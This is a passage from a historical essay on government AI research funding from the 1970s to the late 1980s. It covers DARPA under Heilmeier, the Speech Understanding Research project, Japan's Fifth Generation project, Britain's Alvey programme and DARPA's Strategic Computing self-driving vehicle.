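The strict test also did little direct damage to AI while it lasted. In April 1970 Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to find out how the Pentagon had applied it. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship of Research* followed in June. The Army, Navy and Air Force had disqualified 434 of the roughly 6,600 basic research projects that the department reviewed. For instance, the Navy gave up a 14-year study of diet and tooth decay because most of its personnel did not serve for long. The disqualified projects accounted for $8.8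 million, about 2% of that year's funds, and the services cancelled only $2.2 million of planned spending. GAO warned that these figures understated the loss, since many of the projects had run for years and would probably have continued.

ARPA reviewed about 400 projects and disqualified none, so the strict test ended none of its AI projects. GAO thought the agency had read the law too generously, and questioned a $9.6 million project to develop computer tools for behavioural scientists, which it thought might suit the NSF better. Military officials told the auditors that the right phrases could make nearly any project look relevant.

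ARPA's director gave Congress a different explanation, testifying that he and his deputy had already reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968, looking for work that could make a large military difference. He said the amendment reinforced ARPA's existing policy and made the agency write down each project's relevance. He had an obvious interest in saying that his agency was ahead of the law, but if he was right, ARPA had begun to turn towards military applications before either Roberts's promotion or the amendment.

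The need to justify everything in writing probably affected AI more than the wording of the law did. The National Research Council writes that Roberts and his successors had to defend AI by its immediate usefulness to the military, a higher standard than Congress set in 1970. Some members of Congress were asking about research on chess and checkers programs. A manager who expected such questions had good reason to be stricter than the law required.

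### Heilmeier's questions

George Heilmeier, who had worked on early liquid crystal displays at the electronics company RCA, became DARPA's director around the end of 1974 and stayed for three years. In an interview with DARPA (2007), he recalled that some earlier directors had stopped reading DARPA orders, the documents a director signs to release money for a project. Heilmeier read and commented on every one.

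He also introduced a standard set of questions that became known as the Catechism. Researchers had to explain without jargon what they were trying to do, how it was currently done, and what was new about their approach. They had to set out the risks, the cost and the time required, and propose "midterm and final exams" for the project. They also had to say what difference it would make to national security if they succeeded beyond their wildest dreams, which was probably the most awkward question for a laboratory studying the general principles of intelligence.

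Heilmeier recalled that some universities felt entitled to DARPA's money. One visitor told him, "It's your job just to get the money to us," and objected to being accountable for results. Heilmeier did not name the visitor, who may not have worked in AI, but the attitude resembles the one Newell described.

Licklider, IPTO's first director, returned to run the office in 1974, and his second term provides more direct evidence of pressure on AI. According to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, Heilmeier pressed him to justify AI's relevance to defence, and in April 1975 Licklider emailed the researchers he supported about "a development in ARPA that concerns me". Licklider had built the old funding system on his own judgement of what was worth supporting, but he could no longer rely on that system and failed to get a new research programme on management information approved. *Creating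 the Needed Interface* traces the move from basic research towards products back to Heilmeier's predecessor, Lukasik, so Heilmeier sped up a change that others had started.

Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, sees Heilmeier more as a mediator who worked well with AI's leaders and stood between them and the Pentagon's senior officers. Heilmeier's own recollections offer some support for this. When the interviewer asked how many projects had survived his questions, he could not remember and suggested asking instead how many had changed. He was defending his own record thirty years later, but his answer fits a director who redirected research more often than he ended it.

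Heilmeier said he had to fight for every dollar, because Congress wanted to reduce defence spending and some members preferred to move money from research to weapons systems. He decided to tell Congress each year what had gone badly as well as what had gone well. The Pentagon's legislative staff thought he was crazy, but he believed this candour made Congress more willing to trust him when he proposed something dramatic.

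Robotics was the clearest loser. The National Research Council reports that DARPA moved money out of the field after the Lighthill report and a review by an American panel that included leading AI researchers. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had committed heavily to robots. SRI's work on Shakey had produced lasting advances in planning and machine vision, and the National Research Council blames the criticism that followed on a change in the sponsor's expectations. But SRI had raised those expectations itself by setting out in 1966 to build machines for "gathering, processing, and transmitting information in a hostile environment". Shakey operated indoors and struggled with corridors, so a sponsor that took the original aim seriously had reason to be disappointed, even though the research was good.

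### Speech Understanding Research

Speech Understanding Research, a project Roberts started in 1971, shows how the new expectations worked in practice. It aimed to build a computer that could understand continuous speech. Existing systems could recognise a few hundred words at most, and only if the speaker paused after each one and had trained the system beforehand.

Roberts went ahead against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by John Pierce, who had led the ALPAC review of machine translation five years earlier. Roberts remembered Pierce saying that making a computer understand human speech would be impossible. In a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, Pierce had attacked the "mad scientist and untrustworthy engineers" who thought otherwise.

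Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended a much easier target:

| | What Roberts wanted | What his advisers recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 10,000 words | 1,000 words |
| Speakers | anyone | a limited number of people |
| Conditions | not specified | a quiet room |
| Subject | not specified | restricted |

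Unlike in the usual story about overpromising, the sponsor wanted ten times the vocabulary that the researchers were willing to aim for, and they persuaded him to lower the target.

Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund another five. The annual sum was about four times what Project MAC had been spending on AI at MIT. The five-year total of $15 million was more than Hutchins's estimate of US spending on machine translation before ALPAC. The main contracts went to Carnegie Mellon, SRI, Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation (a spin-off from RAND) and the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN).

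The teams tried quite different methods. Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay programs came to divide the problem among separate sources of knowledge, which all read from and wrote to a shared database called a blackboard. One source might add a candidate word based on its sound, and another might rule it out because it made no sense in the sentence. This design became influential in other areas of AI.

Another Carnegie Mellon program, Dragon, used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of units, such as sounds or words, that the computer cannot observe directly. Each unit has a certain probability of producing a given stretch of sound and of leading to each possible next unit. Dragon searched for the most probable chain, given the recording. It used no information about grammar or the subject under discussion, which put it well outside the mainstream of AI at the time. It was the predecessor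 of Harpy, the most successful system in the project.

By 1976 Carnegie Mellon had demonstrated Harpy and a version of Hearsay, and BBN had produced a system called Hear What I Mean. SRI and the System Development Corporation built a system together, but nobody tested it. The National Research Council judges that Harpy came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them.

DARPA and the researchers had not worked out at the start how they would test the speech-understanding systems. The target of 1,000 words in a quiet room did not specify how many different sentences the words could form or how similar they would sound, both of which affect the difficulty of the test. It also left open whether a system would pass if it misheard a word but still got the meaning right. If people settle such questions only after seeing the results, anyone who dislikes the outcome can dispute the test.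 That is roughly what happened, and some researchers and DARPA managers concluded that the project had failed. DARPA ended it without paying for the second five years.

Licklider thought the project had met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it". In his view, it lacked a conspicuously good device that DARPA could show people, and speech understanding was a little ahead of its time. His explanation seems more convincing than the argument about tests. A recogniser limited to 1,000 words, one subject and a quiet room was a sensible research milestone but of little use to an army. Speech recognition was also slow. James and Janet Baker, who had developed the statistical approach at Carnegie Mellon, moved to IBM in 1975 and built a program there with a 1,000-word vocabulary that took about an hour to decode one sentence.

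The change of management probably made things worse. Roberts had left in 1973 and could no longer defend the bargain he had made with his advisers. The project came up for renewal under Heilmeier, who expected projects to have an agreed final exam and a clear benefit to national security, and this one had neither. The researchers had worked toward the target they were given, but DARPA judged them partly by a standard it adopted later.

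The speech project produced results under a five-year deadline, so the deadline alone cannot explain why people called it a failure. Some observers nonetheless concluded that sponsors should not impose short-term goals on an immature field. The lack of test rules did more harm than the deadline, and DARPA seems to have accepted this. When it returned to speech research in the 1980s, its managers and the researchers agreed on the evaluation methods in advance.

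Roberts set his original goal about twenty years too early for a five- or ten-year project to meet it. In 1997 the Bakers' company, Dragon Systems, began selling a general-purpose program that recognised continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The program descended directly from the Carnegie Mellon work that DARPA funded between 1971 and 1975. Although Pierce was wrong to call the problem impossible, he had good reason to doubt that anyone would solve it soon.

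### How much money the laboratories lost

The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much" as the rules tightened. Roland similarly writes that Roberts and his predecessor secured the support AI needed well into the 1970s. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with the common picture of an AI winter from 1974 to 1980. Skinner, by contrast, refers to a "Crisis in Research Funding" in a chapter title and argues that defeat in Vietnam led people to question defence spending, which squeezed AI.

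Annual figures for IPTO's spending on AI would largely settle this, but the National Research Council's tables of federal AI funding start only in 1984. The evidence for the 1970s therefore comes from particular projects, and it is mixed.

The speech project was itself a large increase in spending, and it began after Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment. DARPA was also still funding basic research after Heilmeier left. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Fikes and Garvey, 2020) includes a recollection by David Israel, a philosophy professor whom BBN asked in the spring of 1978 to advise on a large DARPA project about language understanding. His task was to develop a formal theory of meaning for an artificial language in which computers could store knowledge. A year later BBN hired him full time, although he had never taken a computer science course. This work seems far from any immediate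 military use. The article is a history of DARPA's achievements, so it was likely to include a favorable example, but the example does show that DARPA had not confined itself to short-term applications.

But SRI lost support for robotics, and the speech researchers lost a second phase that would have brought them another $15 million at the same annual rate. Both losses are consistent with the National Research Council's finding, which covers Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford University but not SRI, the fourth of DARPA's leading AI centres. The three universities could have kept most of their money while SRI and particular lines of research suffered heavy cuts.

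Inflation may also explain some of the disagreement. Prices rose quickly in the 1970s, so a laboratory whose budget stayed level in dollars could afford less each year. The National Research Council does not say whether it adjusted for inflation. Researchers had also lost much of their freedom over how to spend the money, and a scientist who had to drop a favourite project might well remember that as a cut even if the laboratory's budget had not changed.

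### Haigh's case against a first AI winter

Haigh argues that histories of AI have concentrated on a few elite laboratories, and that the wider field grew steadily through the supposed winter. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American professional society for computing.

Membership of SIGART, ACM's special interest group on AI, roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by the middle of 1978. It grew by about 19% a year in the first period and about 23% a year in the second, which should have been the worst part of the winter. The growth of computing in general cannot explain this, because ACM's total membership grew by less than 5% a year between 1969 and 1978. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

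These figures are good evidence about belief in AI, because people do not usually join a group devoted to a subject they think is finished. A general loss of confidence should at least have slowed recruitment. Since a winter means lost belief as well as lost money, Haigh has a strong case that the United States did not have one in the 1970s. The figures are weaker evidence about Britain, where confidence did collapse.

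SIGART's membership figures are much weaker evidence about funding. A student or a programmer in industry could join without having a research grant, and the group's bulletin later described part of the AI community as people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Membership could therefore have tripled whether DARPA's spending rose, stayed level or fell. A professor with a large laboratory and a curious newcomer also each count as one member, so even severe cuts at three or four laboratories would hardly affect the total. Haigh accepts that people at the leading laboratories may have been suffering.

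Haigh's second piece of evidence is that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s. Its growth had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period usually remembered as a golden age. This is suggestive, but a count of phrases does not separate enthusiasm from criticism, and Haigh himself mentions a series of books from these years that attacked AI's promises.

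Haigh's explanation for why people remember a winter is persuasive. DARPA's tighter rules hurt the most famous laboratories most, and their researchers and graduates were the people most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. At the main international AI conference in 1977, which drew nearly 1,000 people, Simon, Minsky, McCarthy and researchers from Simon's academic lineage gave six of the nine invited papers. Most of the other attendees had never held a large ARPA contract.

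## Japan's Fifth Generation project and how it ended

In 1979, while American laboratories were adjusting to DARPA's stricter rules, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began planning what became the country's largest national computing project. MITI had spent nearly two decades helping Japanese firms catch up with IBM. *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray, 1993) describes its most admired scheme, a chip-making project that ran from 1976 to 1980 and received ¥30 billion of public money. By 1980 Japanese firms led the world in chip-making, so Western governments took MITI's next announcement seriously.

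At an international conference in October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) proposed a "fifth generation" of computers, to follow machines built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. In 1982 it set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo for the project. Eight electronics companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, lent researchers, all under 35, to the institute.

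MITI wanted more from this project than another attempt to catch up with foreign technology. In *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, Kahaner (1993) reports Koichi Furukawa, who worked on the project, as saying that Japanese computers were by then about as good as foreign ones, and that officials were discussing whether national projects should contribute to world science instead. When the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro visited ICOT in 1982, he wrote that the project would refute the charge that Japan only exploited knowledge from abroad.

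### Why ICOT chose logic programming

The planning committees met well over 100 times and settled on a fairly narrow goal. ICOT was to build a prototype that ran about 1,000 processors in parallel and performed between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. A logical inference is one step of reasoning, such as applying a rule to a known fact. The plan allowed three years for basic technology, four for the main parts and three for the prototype.

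ICOT wanted machines that could reason from large stores of knowledge and use many processors at once. Logic programming seemed to suit both aims. The programmer writes facts and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent", and the computer answers a question by finding rules that lead to the answer. The rules are a form of stored knowledge, and they leave the order of the work largely open. If three rules might answer a question, three processors can try one each. A conventional program is a list of steps to carry out in sequence, which is much harder to divide among processors.

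ICOT started with Prolog, which tries its rules one at a time and goes back to try the next when one fails. Furukawa called its lack of concurrency, the ability to run several processes side by side, a serious problem. The researchers studied newer languages by Shapiro and others, and Kazunori Ueda then designed a simpler one, which became the core of ICOT's language, KL1.

In these languages, each rule carries a condition. Once a rule's condition holds, the program commits to that rule and discards the alternatives. Processors can then work in parallel without keeping a record of every abandoned possibility, but the program can no longer go back and search those possibilities automatically. ICOT therefore got its parallel language by giving up automatic search, which was a large part of what made Prolog attractive for AI.

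### The targets and the public vision

Many people outside ICOT expected far more than a fast parallel computer. Ray describes the popular picture of a machine that would understand spoken instructions, imitate human reasoning and explain its conclusions. The planners also hoped such machines would make programmers and office workers more productive. The formal goal specified only the technologies to develop, the number of processors and a speed.

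Wolfgang Bibel, a German researcher in automated reasoning, had known the project's leaders since 1979. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), he wrote that the first report had included a vision of knowledge engineering "for political reasons", and that the public had mistaken this vision for the final targets.

This seems too kind to the planners. If they included the vision for political reasons, they presumably wanted it to impress someone, and MITI had to negotiate the project's budget with the Ministry of Finance every year. The planners overpromised less than Simon had in 1960, since they set a measurable target and kept it separate from their hopes. But they published both together, and the hopes attracted most attention.

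Sources also disagree about whether MITI promised commercial results. In *Japan's technology policy*, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) answer critics of the project's poor sales by arguing that industrial competitiveness was never its goal. Furukawa's account of the planning supports them. However, Ray reports that MITI had planned for the companies to match its spending. They never did, and the government paid for everything, including the researchers the companies lent. If MITI expected matching money, it must have thought the companies would see some commercial value in the work.

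### What the money bought

The project cost ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and employed around 100 young engineers at ICOT at its largest, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). Companies rotated their people through ICOT, so 184 researchers worked there in the first ten years. In 1991, about 500 more worked on the project at affiliated companies and software houses. Spending totaled about ¥8 billion over the first three years and reached ¥7.2 billion in 1991 alone.

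ICOT first built a workstation that ran a version of Prolog, and then five models of a larger computer, the Parallel Inference Machine. It wrote an operating system for the five models, with about 133,000 lines of code, most of it in KL1. It also wrote a database system and a range of trial applications for them. One application, HELIC-II, used the penal code and past cases to predict the possible judgments in a new case.

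The most convincing result was probably a program that proves mathematical theorems. Such a program searches a branching tree of possible steps, and nobody can tell in advance which branches will grow, so it has to assign work to the processors as it runs. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, writes that ICOT's prover sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors and later settled some open problems in algebra. Shunichi Uchida was one of ICOT's leaders, but Bibel, a specialist in the subject, also praised the speed-up.

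According to Bibel, the machines met the target of 100 million inferences per second, the bottom of the planned range. It is less clear whether they met the target of 1,000 processors. Ray, citing *New Scientist*, says the three largest machines on show in June 1992 had only 256 processors each, and MITI extended the project by a year to pursue the full number. But Furukawa says the extra year was for evaluating and improving the whole system. Uchida later referred to machines with about 1,000 processors, which might mean one machine finished during the extension or the combined total of several machines.

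### How ordinary computers caught up

By then the hardware was losing its advantage. In November 1993 ICOT released KLIC, a program that let ordinary computers run KL1. Uchida reports that it reached 2 million inferences per second on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on a DEC machine. Furukawa's figures imply about 200,000 for a single processor board of the Parallel Inference Machine, roughly a tenth of the Sun's speed and an eighteenth of the DEC's. Bibel's total divided among 256 processors gives about 390,000 per processor, still only a fifth of the Sun's speed.

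This comparison is rough because ICOT's processors also had to coordinate with hundreds of others, and the complete machine was still much faster than any one workstation. But in theory, 27 of the DEC machines, which anyone could buy, would have matched the 100 million inferences per second that the national project took ten years to reach.

The underlying problem, according to Bibel, was that makers of general-purpose computers kept improving them while a small team designed and built a special machine, so the special machine's advantage might be gone by the time it was ready. Furukawa noted that the number of gates on a chip quadrupled about every three years. If ordinary processors gained speed at that rate, a special design four times faster than its rivals would lose its lead during three years of development. Bibel still believed that dedicated hardware would win in the long run, especially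 for logic programming.

ICOT could not easily change course. Ray quotes a March 1992 article in *Nature*, which argued that other kinds of parallel computing had looked more promising since the mid-1980s. MITI had told the Ministry of Finance that it would build a 1,000-processor machine, so it had to continue. One of the article's examples was the American company Thinking Machines, which later failed commercially too, so switching might not have saved the hardware. The criticism of the fixed target is stronger, because the measurable promise that protected ICOT's budget for ten years also tied it to a design from 1981.

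### The evaluations of June 1992

In June 1992 ICOT held a conference to present its results and a workshop to evaluate the project. In *Preface*, the introduction to the workshop's reports, Uchida and Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's director, explain that they asked foreign researchers who had collaborated with ICOT for their opinions. The reviewers were therefore mostly friends of the project, so their criticisms deserve more weight than their praise.

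Bibel admitted that his judgment might be biased. He listed four ways to judge such a project: against its original targets, against public expectations, by its economic effects, and by its total effect on science and society. He chose the last and called the project an outstanding success. He wrote that it would count as "a total failure" by the economic standard, because its economic impact so far was probably close to zero. He did not think this standard made sense for basic research, which can take many years to produce economic benefits.

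Some of his praise went beyond the evidence. He was so impressed by how much software ICOT had written in two and a half years that he took it as proof that logic makes programming faster by orders of magnitude. But he gave no example of the same program written with and without logic programming, which the claim needed.

Shapiro (1992) wrote that the workshop seemed like "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials in the room. One after another, members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" praised the project and urged the officials to keep ICOT going. As far as he knew, nobody had coordinated the speeches, and he allowed that such uniform opinions might be sensible. He then asked for continued support himself, though he had a stake in the decision because his own programming language had influenced KL1.

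Shapiro's main criticism was that ICOT had shown its approach to be practical but not conclusively better than others. He and his colleagues had hoped for proof of its superiority by 1992, with commercial products on the way. He blamed the shortfall partly on how little time was left for writing applications, but mainly on ICOT's having developed them itself, in an artificial setting. He thought the people who needed an application should write it.

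Most speakers also thought the hardware would matter less than the software in the long run, and some called the heavy investment in hardware a mistake. Tick, who had worked at ICOT for a year, found in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that most foreign reviewers regarded the lack of competitive hardware as the main failure. NEC's behaviour also suggests that the hardware was poorly regarded. Ray cites a Japanese business magazine's report that the company left its name off the equipment it showed at the conference to avoid public association with the project.

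MITI's own high-level committee reached a similar verdict. It rated the results highly as academic work but thought they were too far from what the market needed for companies to sell them within a few years.

### Whether this was a funding collapse

MITI announced a two-year follow-on project at the same conference, so Shapiro's colleagues got part of what they wanted. Bibel had suggested five years. The follow-on was much smaller, as Uchida's figures show:

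| Fiscal year (from April) | Budget, ¥ billion | ICOT researchers | Staff from other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7.2 | 90 | 500 |
| 1992 | 3.6 | 60 | 200 |
| 1993 | 1.3 | 40 | 50 |
| 1994 | 1.3 | 40 | 50 |

The budget fell by 82% in two years and the number of people by 85%. From these figures alone, this looks like a funding collapse steeper than any on record for the American laboratories in the 1970s.

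MITI had said in 1981 that the project would last ten years. It funded the project for eleven, until March 1993, and then funded the follow-on until March 1995, when ICOT closed. No sponsor cut the work short. Uchida described one purpose of the follow-on as a "soft-landing", which seems fair, since it gave researchers two years to finish their work and find new posts, time that Lighthill's critics in Edinburgh did not get.

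The project's end was also fairly easy on the staff. Most of the researchers returned to the companies that had lent them, and about 30 people from ICOT and its partner firms moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993. Universities also took some of the Parallel Inference Machines. Odagiri et al. (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, consider the spread of knowledge the project's most important effect. They think a temporary institute with borrowed staff worked well in a country where researchers rarely changed employers, though they doubt it could serve as a model for later projects.

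The software outlasted the institute. Shapiro had warned that it would "simply die" without support from ICOT, partly because it ran only on ICOT's own machines. The follow-on project therefore adapted it for ordinary computers and gave it away. By late 1994, people at about 2,200 sites in 45 countries had downloaded 12,000 files, and dozens of universities used KLIC in teaching. But downloads are weak evidence of serious use, and most of the interest was academic. AITEC News records that a successor body opened in October 1995 to promote the software and advise on the future of computing. The successor continued this work into the 1998 fiscal year.

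MITI continued to fund computing research. It was already starting a ten-year programme called Real World Computing and expected to pay about 90% of the cost. The programme aimed to develop flexible, intuitive information processing similar to a person's, and would try several methods before choosing between them. Its executive director said there were no plans to build even a prototype. MITI had apparently learned not to make a fixed machine its target, though its long-term goal was still ambitious.

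At the 1984 panel on the "AI winter", Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the Fifth Generation failed and the Japanese government immediately got out of computing. That withdrawal did not happen. Logic programming lost its place at the centre of a national programme, which was a real loss for its supporters, but this came at the end of a contract that MITI had honoured. It is therefore poor evidence that sponsors punish overpromising by withdrawing early.

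### Feigenbaum's campaign in the United States

The project's largest effect on AI funding may have been abroad, and it came years before ICOT had much to show. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had helped create DENDRAL, specialized in expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules from human specialists to a narrow task. He campaigned to present the Japanese project as an economic threat, an effort Haigh calls "hugely successful" in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM). Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the US government invested massively in expert systems. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future".

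Feigenbaum co-founded three companies, so his interest in the subject was commercial as well as scientific. His argument was safer than Simon's predictions, because no American researcher would have broken a promise if the Japanese failed. But his warning still implied a promise about expert systems, because losing the lead in them would matter only if they proved as valuable as he believed.

He did not get a single national plan. Ray judges that the Japanese threat did not overcome American distrust of central direction but did win support in Congress for larger budgets at existing agencies. The NSF expanded its funding of computing and AI, and in 1983 DARPA started Strategic Computing, a large military programme.

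A group of American companies also responded directly, founding the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in 1982 and opening a shared laboratory in Austin, Texas. Haigh says the government sponsored MCC. Ray says the member companies paid for it, and the government helped by relaxing the antitrust laws that had discouraged rivals from doing research together. Ray's more detailed account is probably right.

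MCC housed Cyc, a project to give computers everyday knowledge by writing it down piece by piece. Its leader, Doug Lenat, estimated that this would take about 2,000 years of human work. In the late 1980s MCC began to ask for more interim results, and in 1994, as MCC was collapsing, Cyc moved to a private company.

### ESPRIT and the Alvey programme

About 20 national programmes followed the Japanese announcement, according to a count that Ray cites. The European Community's version, ESPRIT, began in 1984 and paid for joint research by companies and universities in different countries. Treleaven recalls in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that before the Japanese conference, European companies and universities had very little contact, even within the same country. He considered the change in how governments organized research the project's main effect outside Japan.

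Britain had first explored working with Japan. It found that the Japanese thought they needed no help with hardware and mainly wanted British academic expertise, particularly in AI, a subject in which Britain had lost confidence less than ten years before. Michie reportedly compared working with Japan to cooperating with a vacuum cleaner. The government instead asked a committee under John Alvey, the head of research at British Telecom, to design a British programme. The committee reported in September 1982.

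The British government announced its response in Parliament on 28 April 1983 (Hansard, 1983). The Alvey programme would spend about £350 million over five years on chips, software engineering, the links between people and machines, and "intelligent knowledge based systems", its name for AI. The government would pay £200 million of this, covering all £50 million of the university research and half of the £300 million of research done by companies. Alvey's committee had wanted the government to pay 90% of some company projects, which would have cost about £34 million more.

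Three departments had to find the public share within their existing allocations, so the Japanese threat moved research funds towards computing without raising total spending. The government also did not know how large the threat was. When a member of the House of Lords asked how much Japan was spending, the minister, Lord Trefgarne, had no reliable figures beyond those in Alvey's report, but felt sure that the amount was "fairly substantial".

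Britain's Alvey programme spent more per year than Japan's Fifth Generation project. Stansell's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* gives its budget as $630 million, which makes the public share about $360 million, or $72 million a year. Japan spent about $38 million a year over eleven years. The exchange rates come from different years, and Alvey covered much more than AI, so these figures do not mean that Britain spent more on the same research. But a minister who had seen them would have found it harder to justify Alvey by pointing to the scale of Japan's effort.

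Margaret Thatcher's government disliked intervening in industry, so its support for a programme on this scale was unusual. In *To every thing there is a season*, Georghiou (2018), who helped to evaluate the programme, repeats a story that the head of the General Electric Company talked her into it. Her government insisted on "pre-competitive" research, which stops well short of a product. It left companies to turn the research into products, and few were willing or able to.

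The Alvey programme was supposed to be the first half of a ten-year plan. Stansell reported in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* that a later committee asked for another $1.5 billion, $800 million of it for research and the rest for applications. The government was still considering this request in November 1987. It announced a successor the following January and launched it in mid-1988, but Ray calls the new programme scaled down, with more of the effort moving to European projects. Alvey projects already under way could continue until 1991–92. As in Japan, the government funded the work for the agreed period and then declined to continue at the same level.

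The official evaluators found that the Alvey programme had largely met its technical objectives and had built a larger community of researchers with better links to industry. But the programme was supposed to make British companies more competitive, and their market shares fell while it ran. Several major firms passed wholly or partly into foreign ownership. Brian Oakley, who directed the programme until 1987, later argued in *Look Back in Alvey* that paying for research is not enough to create a high-technology industry.

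Georghiou thinks the weak commercial results contributed to a second AI winter in Britain, though less directly than Lighthill had to the first. If so, the damaging promise was economic, since the programme's backers had not forecast machines with human intelligence. They had told Parliament that collaborative research would help British firms compete, but the companies that had to turn the research into products were already in decline.

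## DARPA's Strategic Computing programme and the expert systems market

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which started in 1983, grew out of a disagreement over what to promise Congress. Robert Kahn, the director of IPTO, believed that microchips, computer design and AI were ready for rapid progress after years of tight budgets. In September 1982 he proposed spending $648 million to $730 million on them over six years. He would not specify which military machines this would produce, or when, because he thought no one could know. He liked to compare research to the Lewis and Clark expedition, which would have been unnecessary if the explorers could have described in advance what they would find.

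DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, agreed with Kahn about the research but did not think he could sell it. He had sounded out influential members of Congress, who told him that such a large sum needed a clear and hard-hitting case. According to Roland, he wanted specific applications with target dates, and milestones to show that the work was on course. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip designer who had joined DARPA the month before, rewrite the plan. It now offered each military service a machine of its own:

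- The Army would get a vehicle that could drive itself 50 km across country, at up to 60 km/h, to scout a target and report back.
- The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate", a computer in the cockpit that would watch the aircraft's systems, suggest tactics and understand spoken commands.
- The Navy would get a battle management system to help commanders assess threats and plan operations.

Kahn thought the new version was "inflammatory". He agreed to supply the timetable Cooper wanted, but only if the plan named no author. To get the dates, he asked computer scientists where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough money. Most of them already worked with ARPA, so the forecasters were also likely to receive the funds.

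The vehicle would need some 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 per second, whereas expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 per second. Its vision system would need a computer at least 250 times faster than existing ones. According to a draft from July 1983, success would depend on "technological breakthroughs".

Cooper also used the Japanese threat without much believing in it. He and Kahn had visited Japan and come home thinking the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. He later said he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. The argument worked so well that a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee told him to spend substantially more than the $50 million he was requesting for the first year. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983, and DARPA expected to spend about $1 billion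 over ten years.

This overpromising was unusually deliberate. Simon seems to have believed his predictions, but DARPA gave Congress dates that the head of its own computing office thought no one could honestly give.

In December 1984, a year into the programme, a Pentagon advisory panel endorsed the applications. Panel members Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, the president of the research company Mitre, dissented because they doubted that AI was ready. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ripe. He wanted the military to back small, powerful computers, which the market was already improving. Other computer scientists also thought the claims were exaggerated, but they seem to have regarded this as DARPA's problem and not worried that failure might damage the whole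 field. At a conference in 1985, one participant said that Strategic Computing was already a success because "We've got the money."

### The self-driving vehicle

Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who oversaw the applications, wanted the vehicle project to drive progress in vision research. He and a colleague asked experienced researchers what the vehicle could achieve and by when. Kelly found their answers too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent to them". When they protested, he settled for a compromise schedule, which he still thought was too easy and they thought was too hard.

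The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the main contract, worth $10.6 million over three and a half years, in August 1984. DARPA intended universities to supply better vision software, but it signed most of their contracts during 1985 and some in 1986, well after Martin had started. DARPA also added a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first planned one, perhaps to have something to show at that year's budget hearings. Martin therefore built the vehicle largely from parts it could buy.

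According to the Good Science Project's history of the three applications, the first version of the vehicle used a program that found the edges of the road in pictures from a video camera and calculated a line of points down the middle. A second program compared these points with the previous set. If the two sets differed too much, the vehicle ignored the new picture and followed a path calculated from earlier ones. It also needed this fallback because it often moved faster than it could process the pictures. In May 1985 it covered a kilometre of road in about 1,000 seconds, which is walking pace, and steered by camera for about 85% of the way.

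In the harder November 1985 test, the vehicle had to drive at 10 km/h, take a sharp bend, and stop and turn around at a junction, all without the fallback. Martin added a laser scanner and a digital map of the track, and the vehicle passed. In 1986 it reached 20 km/h on a longer course with a few obstacles.

These successes hid slow progress. Changes in the light or shadows across the road could make the vehicle behave differently from one day to the next. Each demonstration took up to six months to prepare, and before one of them Martin ran 400 tests in two months. That left little time to test the universities' ideas. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration road but not in a parking lot.

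In the summer of 1987 the vehicle made its best run, choosing its own route across open country and driving around gullies, bushes and rocks. That November, after another demonstration, DARPA called a meeting of officials and researchers to discuss what to do next. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University told them that the project was "too much demo-driven" and that Martin spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques that would get the vehicle through the next test. DARPA dropped the milestones, stopped developing the vehicle and offered it to researchers as a shared test machine. Few wanted it. Keeping it running would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year, and the Army had never asked for a robot vehicle. In April 1988, a few days after Kelly left the agency, DARPA cancelled the project. The first phase had cost over $13 million.

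Kanade's university, Carnegie Mellon, was building a rival vehicle, so he was not a neutral judge. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, had guessed in 1985 that Martin would be too busy with demonstrations to test new software. He also wanted to see what a university could do for less money. Carnegie Mellon received $1.2 million for its first two Navlab vehicles. Its researchers had no annual speed targets, so they could work on accurate but slow methods and wait for faster computers.

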